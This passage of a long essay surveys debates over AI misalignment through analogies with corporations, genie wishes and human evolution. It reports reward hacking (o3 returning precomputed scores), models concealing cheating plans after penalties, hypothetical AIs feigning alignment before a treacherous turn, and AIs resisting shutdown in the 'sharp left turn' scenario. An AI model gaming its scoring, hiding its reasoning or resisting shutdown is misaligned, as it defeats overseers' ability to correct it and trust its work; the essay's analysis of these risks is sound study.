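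Wells Fargo's managers chose sales as a proxy for profitable business, its employees gamed the proxy, and the bank lost heavily too. It was therefore not simply pursuing profit at everyone else's expense. A corporation contains many principals and agents, and it can be misaligned internally as well as with the public.

The bank was slow to correct the problem. The top managers of its retail division knew about the practices as early as 2002, and in 2004 an internal investigator called the problem a "growing plague". The managers blamed individual misconduct instead of the quotas. The bank dismissed roughly 5,300 employees for the practices from 2011 onward, but the dismissals did not fix the incentive.

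Regulators eventually did better. In 2018 the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, limited the bank's growth until it improved its management. The Federal Reserve lifted that limit in June 2025 (Federal Reserve, 2025) and ended the rest of its order in March 2026 (Federal Reserve, 2026), 24 years after senior managers had first learned of the problem. People inside and outside the bank failed for a long time to correct it, but the bank could not stop them from trying again.

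### Alexander's reply to Chiang

Scott Alexander, the psychiatrist behind the blog Slate Star Codex, answered Chiang in 2018 with *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers*, which accepts more of Chiang's essay than its tone suggests. Alexander agreed that capitalism optimizes for money much as evolution optimizes for reproduction and politics for electability, so he expected companies and future AIs to have things in common. Facebook's staff know that people enjoy meaningful offline relationships, he wrote, but the company has no incentive to use that knowledge.

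He argued that the likeness is no reason to dismiss the danger. Fusion power plants would resemble stars, but nobody concludes that stars are the real fusion plants and people will never build one. If anything, the likeness should make Chiang more worried, because if companies do harm by pursuing a narrow goal with great ability, a more able system with an equally narrow goal could do more harm.

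Alexander was also wary of the claim that technologists were projecting their own faults onto AI. In his own practice, he avoids diagnosing projection unless he knows a patient very well. He described amateur therapists who hear a patient say "I think my husband hates our kids", decide that the patient hates them, and then discover that the husband is abusing them. He added that the worry about AI did not start in Silicon Valley. Bostrom was at Oxford, and the philosopher David Chalmers and the physicist Stephen Hawking took the risk seriously before the tycoons did. This only partly answers Chiang, who had asked why so many technologists believe the story.

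Several readers replied that Alexander had missed the point, since Chiang was writing about capitalism and only used the fear of AI to describe it. They were partly right, but Chiang also wrote that sincere fears need not "reflect a real threat". His direct reason for doubt was that the idea of superintelligence is so vague that one could just as easily imagine a benevolent genie or a mathematician that spends all its time proving theorems. Another reader pointed out that the mathematician might not be safe either, because it could find a use for people's atoms.

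Alexander told his readers that he would answer an argument about AI itself if Chiang made one, and Chiang eventually did. According to Olsen's *Ted Chiang Publishes Article in New Yorker, Appears on Ezra Klein Show*, Chiang argued that an "intelligence explosion", in which programs endlessly design better versions of themselves, becomes less plausible the more one examines its assumptions. Whether that argument is right doesn't depend on what anyone thinks of Silicon Valley.

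### Where the comparison breaks down

Companies are very good at work that many people can share. *Corporations vs. superintelligences*, an entry in the online encyclopedia Arbital, gives the example of Boeing, whose best airliner is far better than anything one of its engineers could design alone. But if a company had needed to win at the board game Go in 2010, it could have done little more than hire the best available player. AISafety.info's *Are corporations superintelligent* therefore calls companies superintelligent only in a limited, collective sense.

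Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, simulated this limit for *Why not just think of AGI like a corporation*. He assumed that the quality of one person's ideas averages 100, with a standard deviation of 20, and that a team always picks its best idea. He reported that a hundred people do only about 25 percent better than one and that a thousand people reach around 135. These figures are too low for that standard deviation, which would give about 150 and 165. His conclusion still holds, because making the team ten times larger adds only about 15 points. Real teams would do worse, since colleagues often have the same ideas and don't always recognize the best one.

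Companies can do an enormous amount of work in a month, but they also consist of people, so they cannot react faster than people do. Miles thinks this is a large part of why governments can control them. Wiener worried about machines too fast to stop, whereas Wells Fargo's misconduct unfolded slowly enough that even a very late correction was possible.

To grow, a company has to hire strangers, train them and get them to work together, because it can't copy its best employee. A program can be copied onto more computers. Arbital assumes that the copies would cooperate perfectly, but that is an open question.

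The people inside a company restrain it too. An executive may turn down a profitable crime for fear of prison, and Arbital notes that if a company had a rival's chief executive murdered, the people who took the greatest legal risks would not receive all the benefits. Directors would also not want their company to pursue its goal in a way that killed them, as a paperclip maximizer would. A commenter on *Counterarguments to the basic AI risk case* adds that large companies find it very hard to keep a massive conspiracy secret. These restraints are strongest against extreme harm, and they did not stop thousands of Wells Fargo employees from going along with cheating customers.

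Finally, companies need other people's cooperation. In the discussion *Dude you broke the future* (2018), one reader argued against Stross that companies adapt because their goals involve dealing with the outside world, whereas the paperclip maximizer's goal requires no feedback from it. A company that killed all its customers would have no revenue, although tobacco companies have kept earning revenue while slowly killing many of theirs.

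### The comparison turned against the alarm

Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, also uses the comparison in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022). She raises the objection that the argument about AI seems to apply to corporations too, and they have not destroyed humanity.

Corporations fit the first three premises fairly well. They pursue goals capably, their goal of profit differs from what people want, and they gather resources and lobby against restrictions. If those premises alone made extinction likely, humanity's survival through centuries of corporations would be very surprising.

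The difference must lie in the fourth premise. People do correct companies, late and imperfectly, so anyone who expects people to fail to correct AI needs a further premise to explain why. The obvious candidates come from the ways AI differs from companies. AI might act too fast for regulators, do without human staff, or find strategies that no person would recognize in time. Each of these claims needs evidence about AI, which the history of companies can't provide.

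*Governments pose larger risks than corporations* replies that Grace picked the wrong organizations, because the most powerful organizations should be expected to pose the greatest dangers, and the governments of the United States and China are far more powerful than any company. This is a fair reply, since governments have fought world wars and built nuclear arsenals, a much less comforting record than that of corporations. But governments, like corporations, depend on people to carry out their orders.

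That dependence is probably the main reason not to take too much comfort from corporations. Their record shows how powerful organizations behave when they need human workers at every step. Stross noted that companies were automating their internal work more and more quickly. If AI systems took over most of it, a company would have fewer employees who could refuse an order or talk to a journalist, and that record would be a poorer guide to how it would behave. Miles left companies that use AI out of his comparison to keep it simple, but by 2026 that leaves out a lot.

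### Which message people heard

Miles noticed that people who accept the comparison then disagree "mostly along political lines". Some conclude that society should control companies much more tightly or even abolish them. Others reply that companies have made people far richer with fairly minor side effects, so AI should be fine too. A third group hopes to learn from how society keeps companies under control.

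People use the comparison to explain how a system can do harm without malice, by pursuing a narrow goal. They also use it to suggest that worrying about AI distracts people from corporate power, which does not follow from the first point. Arbital calls it "derailing" to say that corporations are the real danger without first arguing that superintelligence is harmless or very unlikely. That is a little strict, because people can reasonably choose to work on a present harm without disproving a future one. But their choice of how to spend their time is not evidence about how dangerous AI is.

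Stross mainly used the comparison in the first way, asking what the history of companies could teach people about how AI was likely to behave. He also saw little evidence that self-directed, humanlike AI was coming soon, a view that is much harder to hold in 2026. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* summarized him accurately, recommending companies as "our template" for thinking about AI. But O'Reilly's *Four short links* (2018) reduced the talk to "don't worry about AI", on the grounds that companies were already the runaway artificial entity.

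Chiang's essay encouraged the second use. He wrote that he was far more concerned about the power of Google, Facebook and Amazon than about a superintelligence. He considered but rejected the idea that technology companies were stirring up fear of AI as a deliberate distraction, because Mark Zuckerberg would then have been issuing the loudest warnings and was instead rather complacent. Such details tended to get lost as the essay spread. Alexander quoted it under another title, which said that the real danger to civilization was runaway capitalism, not AI. Salon's *This visionary sci-fi author sees the destruction of human civilization* (2017) blamed "predatory capitalism" in its headline. A few headlines and summaries can't show what most readers believed, but those seen by people who never opened the essays mostly repeated the message about distraction.

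Mishra (2025), in *Corporations as Paperclip Maximizers*, used the comparison in a discussion of education and credited Stross's talk with changing their thinking on the subject.

By February 2026, during a boom in data-center construction, the writer Nicholas Carr had recast Bostrom's story with people as the maximizer and AI as the paperclip, in the essay *Is AI the Paperclip?*, quoted in Nielsen (2026). Carr finds the story more compelling as a fable than as a thought experiment. He argues that it is really "about people making AIs", because people are now harvesting the world's resources in a single-minded attempt to optimize AI.

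This describes the boom well but stretches the original idea. A company builds a data center because it expects to profit from it, so AI is a means for the company, whereas paperclips are the maximizer's final goal. Like Chiang's essay, the fable can't establish whether a superintelligence would be dangerous.

The comparison with corporations helps explain why people with years of warning would not use that time, a question that the gradual version of the paperclip argument left open. If each company expects its rivals to continue, none has much reason to stop alone, even if many of its employees are worried. In 2018, one of Alexander's readers wrote that the most likely builders of a dangerous AI are companies that put money first, so making society less single-minded about profit is part of reducing the risk from AI.

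## Would the machine know what we meant?

An obvious weakness of the genie stories is that a machine clever enough to overpower humanity should be able to work out that nobody wanted a planet full of paperclips. People have argued since at least 2006 about whether this makes the stories incoherent. Language models reopened the argument in the 2020s because they plainly understand most requests.

### The burning building

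In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007), Yudkowsky imagines someone in a wheelchair outside a burning building, with their elderly mother trapped inside. This person owns an Outcome Pump, a device that uses a tiny time machine to reset time unless a chosen outcome occurs. If the owner chooses heads and tosses a coin, it will come up heads.

The Outcome Pump doesn't understand English, but it has scanners and can match patterns. The owner holds up a photo of the mother and sets the device to favor futures in which she is farther from the center of the building. The gas main explodes and flings her body high into the air. The device also has an Emergency Regret Button and strongly disfavors any future in which the owner presses it, but a burning beam flattens the owner before they can do so.

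If the wish rules out explosions, the mother instead falls from a second-story window and breaks her neck. A wish that she survive still wouldn't rule out burns, terror or harm to others from her rescue. Yudkowsky asks whether it would be acceptable for the family dog to die fetching help, or for a convicted murderer to die saving her. People can answer many such questions when they come up, but they can't list them all in advance. He concludes, "There is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality."

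Yudkowsky measures how much information it takes to describe what people want by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given result. A million zeros need only a very short program, while the results of a million coin tosses usually need a very long one. He argues that the description of a person's judgments is finite but long, so any short wish leaves most of them out.

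The story does make the explosion look more likely than it should. Suppose that without the device, a firefighter has a 1 in 10 chance of carrying the mother out, and an explosion has a one-in-a-million chance of throwing her clear. If the device accepts 1 percent of rescues and 99 percent of explosions, a rescue is still about a thousand times as likely. The explosion becomes more likely than the rescue only if the device favors it by more than 100,000 to 1. An incomplete wish is therefore much more dangerous when the device very strongly favors extreme results.

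In a preface added in May 2024, Yudkowsky complained that people were misrepresenting the essay as a claim that a superintelligence would struggle to understand human values, and pointed out that its example does not even contain an AI. He is right about the text, but the misreading is understandable. *Value is complex and fragile*, a 2012 retelling of the same story, warned that a mind with a different architecture "won't share our common sense" and "wouldn't know what not to do". Readers who met the argument there would naturally think it was about a machine that fails to understand.

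### The objection from intelligence

In 2012, the psychologist Gary Marcus warned in The New Yorker that a computer programmed to maximize human pleasure might put everyone on an intravenous dopamine drip. The AI researcher Richard Loosemore replied that year in an article called "The Fallacy of Dumb Superintelligence". He argued that a machine too confused to tell pleasing people from drugging them would be just as confused about everything else, including how to use its weapons, so it would never become powerful enough to be a threat.

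*The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip* (Loosemore, 2014) develops the objection using an older exchange. Yudkowsky had imagined a network trained to recognize smiling human faces, and asked whether a superintelligence that used this network as its goal would cover the galaxy with tiny smiley faces. In 2006 Bill Hibbard answered that such an AI would have to be intelligent enough to control the galaxy, yet unable to tell a smiley face from a human one.

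Loosemore proposed a safeguard he called checking code, which would make the AI ask its programmers before acting on any plan that might differ from what they intended. Yudkowsky had agreed that something like this was a good idea, but warned that an AI told to satisfy its programmers might rewire their brains so that they approved. Loosemore found this absurd because the AI would have to ask about the rewiring too, and could skip asking only if its designers had ranked efficiency above checking.

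He also accused the pessimists of assuming a "Doctrine of Logical Infallibility", by which an AI treats its own conclusions as beyond question. He argued that a really intelligent system would know that its concepts were vague, that new information could overturn its beliefs, and that it sometimes had to cut its reasoning short. Loosemore expected human-level AI to work more like a brain, weighing many weak constraints at once, than like a logic engine with an explicit goal. He was closer to the truth about this than many of the people he criticized, since today's language models are neural networks.

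Pinker gave the objection a much larger audience in his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*. He argued that interpreting what a speaker intends is part of intelligence, not an extra that engineers might forget to install. He joked that only in a television comedy would a robot respond to "kill the light" by taking out a pistol and shooting it.

The objection defeats any version of the story in which a superintelligence simply misunderstands its instructions. To take over the world, a machine would need to predict what people want and how they will react, which is harder than understanding a request for help.

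### Knowing and caring

Rob Bensinger, later a co-author of *The Problem*, replied in September 2013 with an essay called "The genie knows, but doesn't care". He granted that a superintelligence would understand a wish, probably better than the person making it. But this understanding would be part of its picture of the world and might not change its goals. A con artist, for example, has to understand his victims' hopes well, and he uses that knowledge to rob them.

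Checking code could work, but it would have to be part of what the AI cares about. An AI that puts its programmers' honest verdict above everything else will consult them, as Russell's uncertain robot does, but someone has to build in that priority correctly. Loosemore called the required change "trivial". His argument shows that a designer could choose a better goal, but not that an AI would adopt one just by being intelligent if the designer got it wrong.

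The point about infallibility has a similar gap. An AI that wants smiles can doubt whether its plan will produce them and revise the plan, but it can doubt whether smiles are worth wanting only if it has some other standard to judge them by. *Is the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility Taken Seriously?* made this reply to Loosemore. The AI would listen to people's protests and understand that its programmers now thought its goal was a mistake, but it would have no reason to act on this unless they had made it care what they intended.

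Bensinger argued that telling an AI to adopt people's real values as soon as it is clever enough to understand them would not work, because programmers would have to write the instruction into an early, limited AI that did not yet know what "people's real values" meant. They would need to describe the values more crudely, and the AI would go on pursuing that crude description even after it became clever enough to see what was wrong with it.

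This part of the reply depends on the machine getting its goal first and its understanding later. That was a natural assumption in 2013, but developers ended up building AI in the opposite order.

### What language models changed

A language model first learns to predict the next word in an enormous amount of human writing. To do that well, it has to learn how people talk about wishes, promises and harm. Developers then train it further to act as a helpful assistant, and by then it already has a good grasp of what "helpful" means. *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be*, a reply to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, stresses this point, arguing that current AIs need to understand concepts such as honesty at a very early stage.

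Rational Animations' *The hidden complexity of wishes* (2023), released on YouTube on September 27, retold the burning-building story as a warning about AI. Eight days later, Matthew Barnett argued in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023) that the success of GPT-4, the OpenAI model released that March, should make Yudkowsky and his colleagues at MIRI more optimistic.

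Barnett's argument was about a problem that lies between getting an AI to understand human values and getting it to care about them. He asked readers not to take his post as accusing MIRI of predicting that AI would fail to understand those values. An AI might understand what people value but keep quiet or lie about it. People would be better off with a function that gave an honest, readable verdict on any outcome they described. They would still have to make a powerful AI pursue the outcomes the function rated highly.

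Barnett claimed that MIRI had expected the function itself to be hard to obtain. As evidence, he cited a 2017 talk by Soares, which MIRI published as *Ensuring smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive outcome*. Soares showed Mickey Mouse's enchanted broom flooding the room in Disney's *Fantasia* and called it a "pretty realistic" depiction of AI. The first difficulty he named was that the objective Mickey gave the broom left out other things Mickey cared about. Barnett also quoted a 2016 paper in which Soares wrote that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human would be "no easy task".

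By 2023, people could describe an outcome to GPT-4 and ask whether it was good or bad. Barnett judged that its answers were approaching the quality of an average person's, and he offered to bet that AI systems would soon tell valuable outcomes from worthless ones about as reliably as humans. Something MIRI had presented as a serious obstacle was turning out to be fairly easy, so he thought MIRI should lower its estimate of the whole problem's difficulty, even if nobody knew whether GPT-4 cared about human values.

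Yudkowsky replied that he had never, since 1996, thought a superintelligence would find it hard to predict what a human would "thumbs-up or thumbs-down". In his view, the complexity of human wishes matters when people try to put a chosen goal into an AI's preferences, because nobody has a reliable method for doing so and an unreliable one is more dangerous when the goal is complicated. Barnett answered, correctly, that he had never said anyone expected a superintelligence to struggle with such predictions.

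Another reply compared GPT-4 to a telephone. A programmer could write a very short program that dials a random number and asks whoever answers what is good, yet nobody thinks telephones have solved part of the alignment problem. Barnett's defenders said the comparison was unfair, because a person on the phone is slow and lacks context, whereas developers could build a language model into an AI and have the model judge the AI's every decision. That seems to be a real advantage. One of Yudkowsky's allies conceded that they had not expected AI to become so good with language before it could match humans at science.

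Barnett was right that a readable judge of outcomes is progress, and that MIRI's older talks made the lack of one look like a large part of the danger. But "about as good as a human" is a lower standard than it sounds when a machine is searching for anything the judge will approve. Suppose the judge approves one harmful plan in 10,000. If a person shows it ten harmful plans, it will almost certainly reject all ten, but a machine that searches through a million will find about 100 that the judge approves. If one of those scores higher than every safe plan, the machine will choose it.

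This reading makes more sense of Yudkowsky's smiley-face example. Hibbard was right that a superintelligence could tell a smiley face from a person, but the AI in the example used a separate network to score outcomes. It could know that the network was wrong about smiley faces and still fill the galaxy with them, because they got the highest score.

The discussion also covered what developers should ask a powerful AI to want. One contributor argued that a sensible plan would aim for properties such as a willingness to accept correction or a preference for plans with small side effects, rather than put a model's predictions about human moral opinions in charge of a superintelligence. The contributor claimed that these properties are missing from the training data because they are not everyday human values. Another replied that people have written about these ideas at length, so the training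 data does include them. This reply is convincing about the concepts, but training a model on text about accepting correction doesn't make it willing to accept correction.

### What Bostrom had written

In late 2025, LessWrong users argued about what Bostrom had predicted in 2014. One contributor listed ways in which events had contradicted the classic arguments, and wrote that, contrary to Bostrom, AIs would probably understand the goals people gave them before they became superintelligent. As evidence of Bostrom's view, the contributor cited a passage from his chapter on catastrophic failures. A reader objected that Bostrom says the opposite of what the contributor attributed to him in that passage. Both sides consulted language models, and Claude and Gemini agreed with the reader about the passage.

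In that part of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom imagines an AI whose goal is to make people happy. It plans to replace them with a digital recording of a drugged mental state, repeated forever. He then considers the objection that a superintelligence must know this is not what people meant. He answers that the AI "may indeed understand that this is not what we meant", but its final goal is to make people happy, not to do what the programmers had in mind when they wrote the code. He adds that it might still find out what they meant so that it could pretend to care until its treacherous turn. *Superintelligence 12* summarizes the answer the same way.

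The reader was therefore right about the quotation. When pressed, the contributor said the real disagreement was about timing, and this claim has better support in the book. In a later chapter, Bostrom describes a programmer who wants to give an early AI the goal of promoting happiness. Programming languages have no term for happiness, so the programmer would have to build a definition from mathematical operations and the contents of memory. The programmer in this passage has no AI that already understands the word.

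Bostrom wrote as though programmers would have to define human values without help from a machine that understood them, although he did not predict that superintelligent machines would misunderstand people. Language models have made it look wrong to assume that programmers would lack such help. Some participants replied that this changes less than it seems to, because nobody can yet extract a model's exact concept of happiness and make it another system's goal. The contributor partly agreed, and expected bad results from simply training one AI to please another, but thought the problem had gone from practically impossible to "merely tricky".

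### Which genie survives

Language models show that an AI can grasp the ordinary meaning of a request. A story in which a highly capable AI blows up the building because it thinks this is what "get my mother out" means is therefore no longer a reasonable illustration. For everyday requests at least, this weakens one half of the second premise, that people will state a goal wrongly. But understanding a request doesn't protect a user who, like Midas, sincerely asks for something that will turn out badly.

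The story of a genie that understands a wish but acts on something else still applies to AI, even when no programmer writes the wrong goal in code. Developers reward a model for a proxy, such as passing a set of software tests. The model can learn to pursue the proxy while also learning, from the text it has read, that its users wanted working software. Because the wrong goal comes from training, Yudkowsky's laboratory story is a better guide than Bostrom's factory story.

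In June 2025 METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, described several real, small-scale examples in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking*. In one, OpenAI's o3 was supposed to write a fast program, but instead found and returned the answer that the scoring software had already calculated. According to METR, the models could recognize that such tricks went against the user's intentions, and disavowed them when asked, but used them anyway.

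This is hard to reconcile with the idea that a system that understands a request will carry it out as intended. It doesn't show that the models had a settled goal of cheating, or even that they were thinking about the user's intentions at the time, since a model may recognize a trick as cheating only when someone asks about it. Either way, the models had the relevant knowledge but did not act on it.

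Pessimists also owe an account of what evidence would change their minds. One participant in the debate over Barnett's post asked how anyone could know that GPT-4 merely predicts human preferences and does not share them. The question is fair, because people who say that a model "doesn't really care" often don't explain what caring would look like. Good conduct in ordinary use can't settle it, any more than good results in training could with the maze agent. Suppose a programming assistant cares about only one of three things:

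| What the assistant cares about | Honest work scores best | Cheating scores better and the user will notice | Cheating scores better and the user won't notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the user intended | Works honestly | Works honestly | Works honestly |
| The user's approval | Works honestly | Works honestly | Cheats |
| The score | Works honestly | Cheats | Cheats |

Most everyday requests resemble the first situation, in which all three assistants behave the same way. Only the last situation separates an assistant that cares about the user's intention from one that wants approval. Testers can create it by leaving a loophole in a task and giving the model no sign that anyone will check. This becomes harder as models become more capable, because a more capable model may suspect a test and behave as though someone were watching, as Bostrom's AI that pretends to care would.

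Asking the model about its motives is a weaker test. In 2025, OpenAI researchers read the step-by-step reasoning of a model learning to solve programming tasks and found explicit plans to cheat. When they penalized these plans, the model often kept cheating but stopped writing them down. A model's account of its intentions is therefore least trustworthy when developers have trained it to give the account they want.

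Vojta Kovarik, who sided with MIRI in the 2023 debate, proposed a more demanding standard. He granted that current models care about people's preferences to some extent, but asked whether they would do so robustly. A model might also care about other things, such as accurate prediction. In new situations, it might misapply what it had learned, or it might behave well only until someone connected it to a system that searches much harder for ways to reach a goal. He said he would become more optimistic if developers could build models that users could not trick into breaking their rules, without relying on separate filters to catch the attempts.

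Researchers could also look for evidence inside a model. If they found the internal activity that represents what the user wants, they could alter it and see whether the model's plans changed to match. A model that described the altered wish accurately but kept its old plan would be like a genie that knows what we meant and doesn't care. If the plan changed with the wish, even in tasks where cheating would score higher, that would be much stronger evidence of caring than anything the model said about itself.

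## Evolution and contraception, 2007 to 2026

People behave a little like a genie that knows what the wisher meant and doesn't care. In the twentieth century, biologists discovered that natural selection had shaped human desires by favoring whatever spread people's genes. Hardly anyone who learns this decides to have as many children as possible. People keep the same desires and often satisfy them in ways that don't spread their genes, such as having sex with contraception or drinking diet soda.

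Human evolution is the only one of the four stories in which an optimizing process actually produced minds with their own goals, so writers who warn about AI use it as evidence for inner misalignment. The strength of this evidence depends on how closely AI training resembles natural selection.

### Taste buds and screwdrivers

The story owes much of its popularity to two essays that Yudkowsky wrote in November 2007, mainly about human psychology. *Adaptation-Executers, not Fitness-Maximizers* (Yudkowsky, 2007) takes its title from a remark by John Tooby and Leda Cosmides, two founders of evolutionary psychology. An adaptation is an inherited trait that spread because it helped an animal's ancestors reproduce. Tooby and Cosmides meant that animals act on their adaptations rather than working out what would spread their genes and doing that.

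Yudkowsky's main example is the taste bud. Fifty thousand years ago, a liking for sugar and fat led people to the scarcest and most valuable foods. The same liking now leads them to ice cream, which contains more sugar, fat and salt than anything their ancestors ate. Someone who eats too much chocolate may gain weight, get fewer dates and have fewer children, although the taste for sugar spread because it once helped people have more children. Yudkowsky compares the taste bud to a screwdriver. Its designer had a purpose in mind, but the screwdriver doesn't contain that purpose and won't change shape to fit a different screw.

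*Thou Art Godshatter* (Yudkowsky, 2007) asks why natural selection did not produce people who care only about inclusive genetic fitness. Yudkowsky thinks such people are possible in principle. They would eat because they had worked out that reproduction requires food, give up candy as soon as it reduced their fitness, and not have invented condoms.

Yudkowsky's explanation is mostly about the order of events. Brains learned from rewards for millions of years before any animal could reason about its descendants. An animal can't foresee that sugary food eaten in the fall will become fat that keeps it alive to mate in the spring, but an apple tastes good at once. Selection therefore favored brains that found food, sex and allies rewarding, all proxies for fitness. When human ancestors became able to plan, they used that ability to get what they already liked. Rebuilding the brain around the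 idea of fitness would have been a much larger change, and no human had that idea before the twentieth century. Humans were left with many separate drives, which he called "a thousand shards of desire".

### From brains to networks

In *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019), Hubinger and colleagues generalized the idea to cover machine learning. They called the original search process the base optimizer and any optimizer it produces a mesa-optimizer. They introduced the second term partly to replace "optimization daemon", which came from discussions about humans and evolution and made the systems sound too much like people.

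Scott Alexander brought the paper to a wider audience in *Deceptively Aligned Mesa-Optimizers* (2022), and he too explained it through evolution. In simple organisms, selection produced fixed behaviors, such as growing toward the light. In more complicated animals it produced drives, and the animals figured out how to satisfy them. Alexander used himself as an example. He inherited hunger rather than a specific urge to open his fridge and eat a slice of Swiss cheese, and he worked out for himself that doing so would satisfy it. He quoted this example again in *Willpower, Human and Machine*.

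Critics dispute most of the matches between the two cases.

| In human evolution | In AI | Is the match disputed? |
|---|---|---|
| Natural selection | Training | Yes. Selection changes genes, which build a brain that then learns for itself. Training changes the network directly, and developers choose the examples |
| Inclusive genetic fitness | The trainers' objective | Yes. Fitness may only measure how strongly selection favors a trait |
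| A human being | The trained network | Yes. Selection may have produced a way of building brains, not any particular brain |
| Drives such as hunger and lust | The goals a network learns | Partly. It is unclear how far networks have stable goals |
| A world with contraceptives | Use after training | Yes. People who grow up in that world also learn in it |

### The sharp left turn

Soares, in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), used the story to support a bolder prediction. He expects an AI's abilities to generalize to situations unlike its training, but not its good behavior. Evolution did not select humans for rocket engineering, but their general ability to reason carried over to it, and they reached the moon. When they became clever enough to understand how eating serves their genes, they did not start eating for that reason. They invented condoms, and they would fight anyone who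 tried to take away their enjoyment of good food.

Soares imagines a company called OpenMind that trains AIs in video games and other simulations. The AIs learn to pursue objectives that the staff describe in English, to let certain characters remove them from a game, and to avoid strip-mining in *Minecraft*. They also answer moral questions well, and the staff conclude that alignment was easy. Then one AI becomes able to master fields far outside its training. Its habits of accurate thinking carry over, but its willingness to let people shut it down does not, because staying on would help with almost any goal. Soares calls this the "sharp left turn".

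His explanation is that accurate thinking has the same logical structure everywhere, so a system can learn the same lessons about it from many different tasks. Nothing similar pushes an AI's goals toward the ones its makers prefer, because a good planner can pursue almost any goal.

The prediction combines two claims. The first is that a learned goal can diverge from the objective that produced it, and contraception is evidence for this. The second is that the divergence will happen during a sudden leap in ability. To support the second claim, Soares cites how quickly humans overtook other animals in measures such as speed and cargo capacity. Someone can accept the first claim without accepting the second.

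The prediction is also hard to test. Soares concedes that doubters will probably remain unconvinced until it is too late, because he expects little further warning. A language model that answers moral questions well would not reassure him. He says he might change his mind if AI passed certain thresholds of ability without a sharp left turn, but he doesn't say which ones, so nobody else can tell whether AI has already passed them.

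### *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

In 2025, Yudkowsky and Soares made the comparison a main argument of their book for general readers. According to *Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent*, an essay written in response, it is the core of the fourth chapter, "You Don't Get What You Train For". Evolution shaped people to reproduce, yet people don't mind wearing condoms, and Yudkowsky and Soares see no reason to expect training to work better on language models.

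The book also uses the example of sucralose, a sweetener that tastes like sugar but provides almost no energy. Humans like sweetness because sweet foods gave their ancestors energy, yet they have worked hard to keep the taste and remove the energy. An observer who knew only that selection favored energy-rich food would have been unlikely to predict this. The example makes the same point as condoms but is less likely to start an argument about sex and children.

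The worry for AI is that a model trained to be helpful would likewise end up with a different goal. The Midas story leaves out this half of the second premise.

### Was fitness ever the objective?

The comparison assumes that natural selection had an objective for people to depart from. Kaj Sotala denied this in *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target* (2023), using the example of someone who breeds moths for a pale color. Suppose one gene controls the color, every moth carries two copies of it, and each copy is either the pale or the dark version.

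| Copies the moth carries | Moths | Moths the breeder picks |
|---|---|---|
| Two pale | 36 | 36 |
| One pale, one dark | 48 | 36 |
| Two dark | 16 | 8 |

If each chosen moth passes on 100 copies of the gene, the pale version goes from 120 copies to 5,400 and the dark version from 80 to 2,600. Fitness here is the number of copies passed on for each existing copy, so it is 45 for the pale version and 32.5 for the dark one. The breeder wanted pale moths and never thought about fitness, so these numbers only measure how strongly the breeder favored the pale version.

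Sotala argues that natural selection has no fixed target. Pale moths were common in England until factories blackened some cities with soot. Dark moths then became harder for birds to see, so they spread, and when the air became cleaner the pale ones came back. Selection did favor particular traits in humans, such as caring for their children, and people still have those traits. On this view, an AI that developers train steadily toward one objective should stick to it even more reliably than people stick to any one of their many competing desires.

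Limiting family size is also less new than the story suggests. Sotala notes that foragers have long done so by infanticide. Among the Ayoreo of Bolivia, researchers counted 54 cases in 141 births. In a 2022 study, 22 percent of people polled neither had children nor wanted any, so a large majority still had or wanted them.

One commenter replied that the changes in moth color were not arbitrary. Pale and dark moths each spread when their color helped them survive and reproduce, which makes survival and reproduction a better candidate for the objective than any color. Similarly, a program that learns Go by playing against copies of itself must change its tactics as its opponents improve, but its objective is still to win. The commenter also pointed out that the argument doesn't require new desires to appear, only that the effects of existing desires change. In the squiggle version of the paperclip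 story, the AI wanted squiggles all along and pleased people only while they could switch it off.

In response, Sotala separated a weak version of the argument from a strong one. Sotala accepted the weak version, that a behavior may stop serving its original purpose when the environment changes, but rejected the strong version, that evolution gives reason to expect an AI to depart so far from its intended goal that the goal becomes practically unrecognizable. Human motives do seem to have changed too little to support the strong version, since modern people can read Homer and understand what the characters want.

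The commenter thought the argument needed only the weak version, because a general desire can lead to entirely new behavior when people gain new means. People had long feared death, been curious and cared about others, but for most of history they had no way to eradicate a disease. Once they did, those same motives led them to wipe out smallpox. An AI could likewise start to act very differently without any change in its goals.

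### Eight billion people

*Evolution Solved Alignment* (Cannell, 2023) accepts that selection has something like an objective, but argues that humans have met it very well. Jacob Cannell estimates that humans have done more than 10,000 times as well as a typical species of great ape. In his view, only the score on that objective matters, regardless of whether people think about their genes. He adds that if intelligence tended to make species lose interest in reproducing, archaeologists should have found ruins left by extinct species of intelligent dinosaurs or elephants.

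Critics answered that selection favors genes whose share of the population grows, even if the population itself shrinks. Suppose that half of a population of 1,000 animals carry a gene that makes them take food from the others. Carriers leave an average of one surviving offspring each, and the others leave 0.8. The next generation has only 900 animals, but the carriers' share has risen from 50 percent to about 56 percent. Such a gene can keep spreading until the species dies out, so population size doesn't measure what selection favors. Most people could do much more than they do to increase their genes' share, and many know this and don't mind.

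Cannell replied that the exact measure is a detail, because humans have not failed by any reasonable one. He also argued, correctly, that predicted extinction by AI cannot count as evidence that evolution failed, because that assumes the conclusion. But his success score has a problem, because it is mostly a by-product of people wanting food, safety and families. When people gained more control over how many children they had, they generally chose to have fewer.

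Soares gives another answer to people who say that humans care about fitness well enough. He agrees that most people love their children, but asks whether they would love them any less if the children could move their minds into computers and leave their genes behind. He also describes an offer to kill someone immediately and turn their atoms into a machine that spreads their genes as effectively as possible, and a person who cared only about fitness would find it hard to imagine a better one.

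Soares believes that an AI would create a bad future if it valued goodness only as much as people value their genes, because a small mismatch tends to grow as the AI gains more ways to pursue what it wants. He treats this as a separate and more debatable claim.

One reader put almost this question to Cannell, asking whether a single superintelligence would be a success if it cared about human welfare only as much as a randomly chosen person cares about having the most descendants possible. Cannell said it would not, because the chance of disaster would be fairly high. He expects instead that many AIs will share power and that their differences will tend to cancel out, so that together they serve people well. His optimism therefore depends less on human evolution than on the fourth premise and on whether many partly aligned AIs would restrain one another.

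### Genes build learners

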